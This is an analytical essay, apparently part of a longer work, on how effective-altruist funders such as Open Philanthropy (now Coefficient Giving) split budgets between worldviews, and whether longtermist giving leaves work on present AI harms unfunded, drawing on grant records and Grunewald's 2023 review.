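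Greaves and three co-authors argue that caution about one's own contribution can conflict with benevolence. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If each wants to be fairly sure of making a difference, they all choose the certain option and save 1,000 people. If they all took the gamble, they would save 2,000 on average, with a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also rejects risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare, but allows that there may be other reasons to support several charities.

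People who are averse to ambiguity prefer known odds to unknown ones, and they give extra weight to the worst estimate they consider reasonable. Suppose a foundation can't tell whether spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 or one in a billion. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected number saved is either 1 billion or 100,000. A foundation that considers only the lower estimate should choose bednets. If it gives the higher estimate a weight of 1%, AI safety saves about 10 million lives in expectation, far more than bednets would.

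This aversion can favour splitting when two projects depend on opposing assumptions. Suppose the foundation thinks an AI catastrophe would come either from people misusing AI or from systems pursuing their own goals, with the chance of misuse anywhere from 25% to 75%. It can fund a programme against each danger, and spending the whole budget on one programme does 100 units of good if its danger is the real one. That might be worth only 25 units in expectation, while an even split is worth 50 whatever the true odds are.

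Both of those programmes would belong in the longtermist bucket, though. Biased hiring software doesn't become more common if an AI takeover becomes less likely, so present AI harms aren't an alternative to catastrophic risk in this sense, and funding work against them doesn't hedge against being wrong about catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill add that an altruist should be concerned with ambiguity about how well the world goes, which bednets may do nothing to reduce.

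### Whether these are the right buckets

Critics object that the number of buckets is arbitrary, yet it determines how much each one gets if the budget is split equally. Two questions, whether to focus on the far future and whether to count animals, produce four worldviews. Two are longtermist, so longtermism would get half the money. But the 2018 update for Open Philanthropy treats those two as nearly the same, since a flourishing and robust civilisation would serve both. Combining them leaves three buckets, and longtermism would get only a third.

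Weighting buckets by credence avoids this problem if two versions of a worldview split its share, but under some rules the split still changes the result. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an example in which an AI agent can divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. The agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting it, and 40% in a duty-based theory that forbids this. Each theory has a voting budget equal to the agent's credence in it, and its vote is the square root of that budget. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the duty-based theory comes in two versions with 20% credence each, their combined vote rises to 0.89 and they win, although the agent is still only 40% confident that diverting the trolley is wrong.

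Another criticism is that the buckets don't justify the grants made from them. A philosopher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that ignoring animals is a poor foundation for global health work, and that someone who cares only about reducing suffering in the near term might have to prioritize shrimp over poor people. He proposed three different buckets: reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and taking long shots with very large potential benefits. Malaria prevention would belong in the second, because healthy children grow up to do things that benefit others.

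He described the change as conservative in practice, but a commenter replied that it would transform the work. A funder trying to increase humanity's capacities would favour people likely to contribute more in future, and might stop helping people in extreme poverty. The proposal wouldn't obviously help people harmed by AI systems either. If biased software rejects one applicant and the employer hires someone equally productive, the injustice may hardly affect humanity's total capacity.

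Cotra and Berger both described a split that had less to do with philosophical doctrine than the labels "longtermist" and "near-term" suggest. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the longtermist team tried to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, and the near-term team the best utilitarian economists. She compared following the longtermist argument to riding a train to "crazy town". The near-term team gets off before existential risk becomes the only thing that matters, but it still values eradicating malaria partly for children not yet born. Berger told 80,000 Hours that he valued near-term work for the chance to save many lives, learn from the results, and look back and see that it had made a difference. His work didn't rest on the view that helping people sooner is better.

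By then the three buckets were already giving way to smaller ones. Cotra expected perhaps 10 or 20, each with an estimate of how much good it did per dollar. Staff would also consider how quickly they could see results and how easily they might be deceiving themselves. This answers some of the complaints that the categories were arbitrary, since a cause no longer has to fit one of three philosophies. It also leaves more to the judgement of staff, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether they had considered a cause fairly.

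### How present AI harms can lose in every bucket

Dividing the budget protects near-term work in general, but work on present AI harms still has to compete for funding within each bucket. The table shows how an audit of hiring software would fare under the 2018 plan.

| Bucket | How staff would judge the audit | What it would compete with |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Its effect on the long-term future | AI safety and biosecurity |
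| Near-term, human-centred | How much it improves people's lives | Malaria prevention |
| Near-term, animal-inclusive | The same, but counting animals | Campaigns to free hens from cages |
| Straightforward charity | How many people it clearly helps, and how much | GiveWell's recommended charities |

In the longtermist bucket, the people the software rejects count for almost nothing compared with the future, so to get funded, the audit would have to improve the far future about as much as a good AI safety grant does. Staff also have no reason to pass spare money to another bucket. In 2021, Berger told 80,000 Hours that the longtermist team was spending far less than its budget because it didn't know where to put the money.

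The near-term bucket gives full weight to the rejected applicants, but projects to help them also face severe competition there. Berger agreed with a rough estimate that giving money to the world's poorest people does 100 times as much good as giving it to people in a rich country. He thought GiveWell's top charities did about ten times as much good as giving cash to the poorest. To match those charities, work that helps people with average American incomes has to do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as handing them the money. Open Philanthropy had looked for American policy and science projects that effective, but most of what it found seemed closer to 10 times than 1,000.

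A foundation can therefore reject premise 3 and still give nothing to work on present AI harms. It might sincerely value both present and future people and split its budget evenly between them, but spend the entire near-term half on malaria prevention. It could truthfully say that it funds both near-term and long-term work. But if it promised money for present AI harms in particular, it would break that promise, and if its staff already knew how the audit would rank in each bucket, the charge of insincerity would still apply.

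Separate buckets also disadvantage projects that do fairly well by several standards. Suppose a foundation puts $100 million in each of two buckets. The table shows how much good $1 million does by each standard, in units that aren't comparable between the two columns.

| Project | Longtermist standard | Near-term standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 30 |
| Bednets | 0 | 100 |
| Limits on AI surveillance | 70 | 70 |

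The surveillance project comes second by both standards, so it gets nothing. AI safety and bednets each get $100 million, and together they do 10,000 units of good by the longtermist standard and 13,000 by the near-term one. If the staff of both buckets had spent the $200 million on the surveillance project instead, the project would have done 14,000 units of good by each standard.

The two teams should therefore make a deal. The 2018 update for Open Philanthropy allows imagined deals between worldviews, and it mentions scientific research that served one bucket's goals while reducing the risk of pandemics. But the scores in this example are generous. If the project did only a thousandth as much for the far future as AI safety work, the longtermist team would have no reason to take part in the deal. A deal is more likely for limits on AI surveillance, which might help prevent a permanent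 dictatorship, than for an audit of hiring software.

### What could earn present AI harms a share

The 2018 plan set aside some money whose allocation didn't depend on comparing worldviews. The policy funds were partly meant to attract good staff and gain experience. Open Philanthropy kept funding American criminal justice reform for reasons like these, including the work's relatively short-term goals and its success in interesting other donors. A programme on present AI harms could have offered similar advantages, but it would have had to share a policy budget of at least $50 million a year with other causes. Berger also later said that the criminal justice programme still faced a cost-effectiveness bar.

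A bucket for justice or human rights would be a more direct solution. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she felt drawn to a "freedom worldview" concerned with human rights, free speech and police brutality, but that Open Philanthropy didn't put much money into such causes. A worldview could get a bucket only if it was impartial between people and sensitive to how many a grant would help. That excluded the view that charity begins at home, and it might also exclude the view that some injustices deserve a response however few people they affect.

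Even a human rights bucket might not pay for the audit, because staff who spent the money where it prevented the worst violations might choose to help political prisoners or people in forced labour. A funder has a stronger reason to address present AI harms if it is partly responsible for them. Cotra recognised this kind of reason when she said she felt partly responsible for terrible things happening in her own country. A foundation that had made money from AI companies could have a similar reason to help the people harmed by their products, even if it could help more people elsewhere. Neither the longtermist nor the near-term standard includes that responsibility.

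A funder could honour such a duty through the straightforward charity bucket without building a worldview around it. Karnofsky wanted to be an ethical person by many standards, and he thought that giving nothing, or a trivial amount, to proven ways of helping poor people would fall short. In the update for Open Philanthropy, he judged that less than 1% would be clearly too little and more than half too much, and that about 10% seemed reasonable. He also saw the money as a costly signal of good values, because he thought that if he were less immersed in subjects such as AI risk, he would distrust a funder without such an allocation. Some of his fellow board members worried more about deceiving themselves.

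A funder could treat an "address both" pledge in the same way, by reserving perhaps 5% of its budget for present AI harms and choosing the best projects within that limit. Those projects wouldn't have to outperform AI safety work or bednets. But the funder would have to say openly that it was making an exception to its usual method, and explain why this cause deserved one when others did not.

The 2018 update also describes an "outlier opportunities" principle. In its hypothetical example, Open Philanthropy spends $100 million on reforms for hens that, after weighting for species, do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Staff then discover a treatment for a rare disease that does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as those charities. Although this is less than half as good as the hen reforms, Karnofsky thinks there is a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment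 because such a chance to help people is so unusual. An extraordinarily cheap way to stop a harmful AI system might also qualify, if the funder already takes seriously a worldview under which it counts as extraordinary.

Better estimates could strengthen the case for funding work on present AI harms without any change to the buckets. Suppose a $1 million legal campaign stops a faulty American system from wrongly withholding $2,000 a year from each of 50,000 families. The families would receive an extra $100 million in one year, 100 times the campaign's cost. If their incomes are a fifth of the average, so that each dollar does five times as much good, the campaign is worth 500 times its cost, half of what it needs to match the best global health charities. If the fault would otherwise have lasted two years, the campaign would match them. It would be worth more if it also kept some families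 from losing their homes, or led other agencies to fix their own systems to avoid being sued.

The same method might favour work on AI harms in poorer countries, where losing the same amount of money does more damage. A campaign to recover unpaid wages for people who label training data, or to stop AI-assisted fraud against people living on a few dollars a day, would need far less leverage than a similar campaign for Americans. To learn whether any of these projects belongs in the near-term bucket, a funder would have to pay someone to measure how much the victims lose, how long the harm would have continued, and how often such campaigns succeed.

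## What the funders have paid for

Grant records offer a check on the collapse argument that doesn't depend on what funders say about themselves. A funder that follows astronomical expected values should give almost nothing to near-term causes in any year. If it starts with a mixed budget, it should cut near-term causes first when its assets fall, and keep cutting them as its estimate of catastrophic risk rises. A funder that divides its budget between worldviews may also cut near-term grants in a bad year, but it should still give near-term causes a substantial share.

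Suppose a foundation spends $300 million a year on near-term causes and $300 million on catastrophic risk, then has to cut its budget to $400 million. With fixed shares, each gets $200 million. If the foundation instead ranks every dollar by its effect on the far future, catastrophic risk keeps its $300 million and near-term causes get $100 million. A further cut to $300 million would leave near-term causes with $150 million under fixed shares and nothing under the longtermist ranking.

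A fall in near-term grants therefore fits both hypotheses, so we have to look at where the fall stops. Years of growth are weaker evidence, because a foundation with more money than AI safety groups can use might give the surplus to malaria nets whatever it believes about the far future.

### The cuts of 2023

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had to cut its near-term giving in 2023 because its available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* that the charities GiveWell recommends would receive $300 million over three years. That was $100 million a year, down 71% from $350 million in 2022.

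The cut was more than twice as deep as the fall in assets, which was only part of the reason for it. Berger and Oehlsen said that a growing number of good grants against catastrophic risks and "events in the world" had also led them to reconsider how to divide the budget, and that they now planned to spend less on global health and wellbeing than they had expected. The collapse argument predicts a shift in this direction.

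Even after the cut, GiveWell's charities would get as much per year as in 2020. Berger and Oehlsen expected the whole global health and wellbeing portfolio, which includes work on farm animals and scientific research, to stay at roughly its 2021 level.

GiveWell's share fell further than the rest because of the portfolio's funding bar, which is the least good per dollar that staff will accept. Staff raised the bar from about 1,100–1,200 in 2022 to slightly over 2,000 in 2023. At 2,000, a grant must do as much good per dollar as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $50 spent.

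Suppose a malaria programme can use ten equal grants that each score 1,500, while an advocacy programme has five possible grants scoring 10,000, 6,000, 3,600, 2,200 and 1,300. Raising the bar from 1,100 to 2,000 rules out all ten malaria grants but only one of the advocacy grants. Berger and Oehlsen thought GiveWell's grants were more like the malaria programme, since it is easier to buy more nets than to find more good campaigners. GiveWell also expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024, enough to pay for many of its best opportunities.

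The 71% cut mostly reflects a comparison between near-term causes, so it is limited evidence about longtermism. The money that remained is also limited evidence of lasting commitment, because about 75% of the portfolio's projected internal spending for 2024 came from budgets already promised to staff. Berger and Oehlsen felt obliged to let GiveWell adjust gradually, and they warned that this might be their last large commitment to it. GiveWell didn't expect the support to continue past 2025. Only later grants could show whether this was a slow exit from near-term giving.

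### Growth in 2025 and 2026

What happened next was rapid growth, mostly in AI safety at first. The table shows three of Coefficient Giving's largest lines of spending.

| Commitments, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 87 | about 100 planned | 1,000 |
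| GiveWell's share of these three lines | 31% | 19% | about 47% |

The 2024 figure for GiveWell comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The 2025 figure is the yearly rate announced in 2023. The table leaves out farm animals, lead poisoning, housing and scientific research, so the last row understates the near-term share of the whole budget. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and AI safety and biosecurity together account for at most about 42% of that.

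Until the end of 2025, a critic could have found some support in these numbers. In December, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, about enough to reverse the earlier fall of a third. Yet the amount set aside for GiveWell's charities in 2026 was $175 million, half of what they had received in 2022, while funding for AI safety had doubled in a year.

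In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had previously committed to them (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In August, it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which GiveWell contributed $64 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

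This is hard to reconcile with the idea that astronomical numbers determine the whole budget. With a benefit ratio of 4,000 and logarithmic returns, near-term causes would get about $250,000 of every $1 billion. Even in 2025, the year with the lowest share in the table, the planned amount for GiveWell's charities alone was 400 times that.

Estimates of the danger from AI were rising at the same time. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI and biosecurity says she now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, and gives this as a reason to spend more on AI safety. Berger wrote in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. If higher estimates of risk drove near-term grants towards zero, that should have happened during this period.

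Shorter timelines for transformative AI gave Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures a reason to spend global health money sooner. They expect that transformative AI, if people navigate it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health grants, so they want to use more of the money while poor people still need it. They consider this a secondary reason. Their main reason is that they expect much larger donations to global health in future, from Good Ventures and others, and want to save lives now, while it is cheaper.

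Both reasons concern timing, so the $1 billion is weaker evidence of how funding is divided between worldviews than it appears. Suppose a foundation has set aside $3 billion for near-term causes over ten years. It could spend $300 million a year, or $1 billion in the first year and about $222 million in each of the other nine. The near-term share of the first year's budget would be much larger under the second plan, even though the division between worldviews would be the same. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge" and says the future funding it is counting on may never arrive. Its spending in 2028 or 2029, after the surge, will be a better test.

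Coefficient Giving's stated policy hasn't moved towards a single standard either. Its *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Staff allocate money according to how credible they find each worldview overall, because they doubt that any common scale can compare them. They have no precise formula, and they accept that this approach doesn't maximise impact by any one standard. The policy therefore rejects premise 3, though staff say they might choose differently if they came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominates.

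These shares will be harder to interpret from now on because Coefficient Giving has moved from one main donor to many, which it gave as part of the reason for its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of its funding in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. If one of them gives $100 million only for AI safety, the share for AI safety goes up without anybody having decided that health matters less. Berger warned that it was increasingly wrong to think of the organisation as a single top-down funder.

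### Funds with a narrower remit

Some funds give nothing to near-term causes because they have a different purpose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund aims to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from many people, makes grants mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics. Neither fund's stated purpose includes a pledge to address both present harms and catastrophic risks, so neither breaks a promise by not funding work on problems such as biased hiring software.

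The funders' records are weak evidence for or against the collapse argument. A fund for the long-term future will spend almost all its money on the long-term future whether its donors are strong longtermists or people who also give generously to malaria charities. EA Funds, which set up the Long-Term Future Fund, has also offered separate funds for global health and for animals. A donor who wants to support more than one of these causes can divide her money between the funds, and only her own accounts would show the split.

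Unlike a single foundation with several budgets, this arrangement lets each donor see what she is paying for. But it does no more to protect funding for work on present AI harms. If no fund exists for that work, a donor who divides her money between every fund on the list will still give nothing to it.

### Money for present AI harms

Web searches turn up no grants from Coefficient Giving, under either of its names, whose stated purpose is work on discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse or fraud involving AI. Its spending on malaria doesn't show whether it funds work on the harms that AI already causes.

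That is weaker evidence than a complete list of grants would be. Berger wrote in 2025 that the public database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work, because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and that staff might stop maintaining it. The organisation now lists selected grants on the pages of its individual funds. A small grant to a civil rights group could easily be missing, and a keyword search would miss a grant whose description doesn't name the harm. A programme worth tens of millions of dollars would be much harder to overlook.

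The closest match is a call for proposals from June 2026. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on helping AI improve health and wellbeing, with particular attention to risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. University at Albany's *Co-Efficient Giving* lists technical assistance to protect emerging economies from labour-market disruption as one example of what the call might fund.

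Critics care about people losing jobs to AI, but the call is mostly about preparing for changes that more powerful systems may bring. Even if all $30 million went to workers, it would be about 3% of what the organisation expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The money comes from the global health and wellbeing side of the budget.

The reasons given for the organisation's AI grants concern catastrophic risk rather than present harms. Longterm Wiki reproduces part of the organisation's call for proposals on AI governance, which describes "extreme risks" such as the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity and asks for work in six subject areas that would help people avoid them. Some of this work might help people now as a side effect. For example, a law that forces companies to report serious failures could cover a faulty benefits system as well as a dangerous model.

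Counting grants by recipient can overstate funding for work on present harms. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a Princeton project led by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing inflated claims about AI. The grant paid for a benchmark of how well AI systems can do AI research and development, an ability that worries people who fear a rapid loss of control. A critic of existential risk talk who saw only Narayanan's name might expect the money to be for present harms.

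On the near-term side, a software audit would have to compete with grants like the $10.2 million GiveWell recently recommended to add iron to wheat flour in India, and few audits can help people as cheaply. GiveWell estimates that the grant will reach about 30 million people a year for 17 cents each and reduce anaemia, which causes fatigue and complicates pregnancy.

Health and wellbeing grants became easier to win in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for them from about 2,000 to about 1,000. A year of healthy life may now cost $100 instead of $50. For example, a $1 million audit might stop a faulty system from wrongly cutting off benefits to 10,000 people. To meet the new bar, the audit would have to save each person one year of healthy life, rather than the two required before.

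The change would also help the legal campaign that saves each of 50,000 poor American families $2,000 a year. On the earlier assumptions, the campaign is worth 500 times its cost for each year of wrongful cuts it prevents, so to qualify it now has to prevent two years of cuts instead of four. Government systems sometimes go wrong for that long. So work on present AI harms might qualify for this money on ordinary cost-effectiveness grounds, if someone could show that a campaign would succeed and that the agency wouldn't have corrected the fault anyway.

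Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites proposals for new funds, each with one person responsible for solving a particular problem. It offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea, or $10 million to $50 million or more to start operating. A fund for victims of AI-assisted fraud in poor countries could apply, but it would have to persuade staff that it might eventually use $100 million or more from other donors.

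### Grunewald's review of attention and funding

Even if longtermist funders give little to work on present AI harms, they don't set that work back unless the money or attention would otherwise have gone to it. Grunewald's December 2023 review examined five kinds of evidence for signs that concern about existential risk had drawn resources away from it that year.

Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order, which addressed present harms, and to bills in Congress on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. The AI Safety Summit in Britain fitted the distraction theory better, since three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said that other international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

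The second kind of evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. Grunewald estimated how interest in 14 people, organisations and subjects connected with present harms changed as interest in existential risk rose. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. For ten of the 14, the estimate was too imprecise to tell a rise from a fall. Of the other four, two rose and two fell, including "AI ethics", which fell by only 0.1.

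These estimates depend on a simple causal model in which general interest in AI is the only thing that drives interest in both existential risk and a topic such as algorithmic bias. That is unlikely to be true, since a scandal at an AI company, for example, might lead people to search for both. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak.

The third kind of evidence was researchers' Twitter follower counts. Several critics of AI companies gained followers faster during and after the wave of news about extinction. This evidence is weak too, because ChatGPT had made everyone who wrote about AI more prominent.

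For funding, Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. Adding up the listed grants by year gives these totals:

| Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 | $1,830,000 |
| AI for the People | $500,000 | $350,000 |
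| Distributed AI Research Institute | $2,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Total | $3,070,000 | $3,280,000 |

The total rose by about 7%, less than inflation over those two years. The figures are hard to compare because most of the grants cover several years, and some of the 2021 money was still funding work in 2023. They show neither a collapse in funding nor much growth. Grunewald added that foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities, and that MacArthur might have made its 2023 grants before the alarm about extinction began.

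The last kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where people sometimes say that worrying about climate change doesn't distract from pollution or habitat loss. Grunewald doubted the comparison. Most people who care about the present effects of climate change also care about the future ones, whereas many people who work on present AI harms think the extinction risk is imaginary. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what happens when two groups disagree about whether one of the dangers exists.

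Grunewald concluded that there was some reason to think concern about existential risk had not reduced the attention or resources for present harms so far. None of the five kinds of evidence was conclusive alone. Grunewald worked in AI governance, was closer to the people who worry about extinction, and had come to think the question less important than how large the risks are. If both sides agreed about that, they would have little left to argue about.

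Much of this evidence is now old, and later funding figures suggest growth rather than decline. Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition of ten American foundations, has begun making grants. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a blog post from a company that serves grant applicants, reports $3 million for a project on AI and civic life led by the research institute Data & Society, and $10 million reserved for an open call in summer 2026. The first $18 million is under 4% of what the coalition promised over five years, so it is too early to say how much will go to people harmed by AI.

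Neither Grunewald's funding figures nor the newer ones cover longtermist funders. Ford and MacArthur were never likely to move their money to AI safety because of a calculation about 10²⁴ future lives. Their grants help answer the complaint that talk of extinction deprives other causes of support, but they can't show whether a longtermist funder has kept its own promise.

### How 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus

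80,000 Hours went further than any of the funders above when its view of AI changed. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still advised people on careers in many other fields. In 2025 it announced it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence.

Its staff gave three reasons. They thought such systems might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that the risks were significant and that few people were working on them. For that year, they planned to understand the subject better, explain to readers how to help, and connect them with suitable jobs.

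An organisation that had spread its effort over many causes concentrated on one, which looks like what the collapse argument predicts when estimates of risk rise. But it gave urgency and neglectedness as its reasons, and someone who counted only people alive today could accept both. We therefore can't tell from the change whether the number of future people influenced the decision.

80,000 Hours also kept its existing articles and podcasts available, including those on other problems. A reader can still learn about careers in global health from an article written in 2023, but the staff's new research is on other topics, and the older advice will gradually go out of date. Similarly, a foundation that let its current health grants run to the end and made no new ones would still report substantial near-term spending for several years after deciding to stop.

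80,000 Hours publicly announced that it was narrowing its focus, and its staff explained that AI now came first. Donors who had supported its broader advice could take their money elsewhere. It would be odd to call the organisation insincere for announcing the change, though a critic can reasonably think it chose the wrong priority.

### Motives and alternatives

Even a complete list of grants would leave the funders' motives uncertain. For example, two of the people responsible for the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities describe its purpose differently. Berger sees grants backed by strong evidence as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, since much of Coefficient Giving's other work is riskier. Otis Reid, who leads its global health and wellbeing work, thinks a comparison of cost-effectiveness already covers everything that matters. Good Ventures could have given the same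 sum if only one of them were right, or if it had simply wanted to spend its money faster.

A critic looking for bad faith faces the same difficulty. If a foundation funds civil rights groups only to win allies for a law on catastrophic risk, its accounts will look the same as a sincere funder's until the law passes. Even if the grants then stop, the foundation might have run out of money or found a better group to support.

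The records also don't show what would have happened without a grant. When a charity evaluator has many donors, an extra dollar from one of them funds whatever the others would have left unfunded. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants for 2026 as of July, close to the $418 million GiveWell committed in all of 2025. GiveWell had also lowered its funding bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it estimated might allow about $90 million of grants that it wouldn't otherwise have made in 2026. Those grants are a better guide to what additional money achieves than GiveWell's average grant.

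The same problem applies to present AI harms. Suppose Coefficient Giving paid $1 million for an audit that the Ford Foundation had been about to fund. If Ford then spent its $1 million on a second audit, people harmed by AI would gain as much as if Coefficient Giving had funded something new. If Ford spent it on an art museum, they would gain nothing, even though Coefficient Giving's accounts would show a grant for work on present AI harms.

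It is also unclear what Good Ventures would have funded if it had never become interested in catastrophic AI risk. Its other large causes suggest that the money would probably have gone to bednets and freeing hens from cages, with little or nothing for audits of hiring software. If so, critics in AI ethics have lost less funding to longtermism than critics in global health have.

Finally, the accounts don't show what a promise meant. At least up to 2026, Coefficient Giving had not abandoned people alive today, contrary to what someone might have predicted of a longtermist funder. But it has almost no identifiable spending on people harmed by AI, and none of the four worldviews it lists gives special priority to harms caused by AI.
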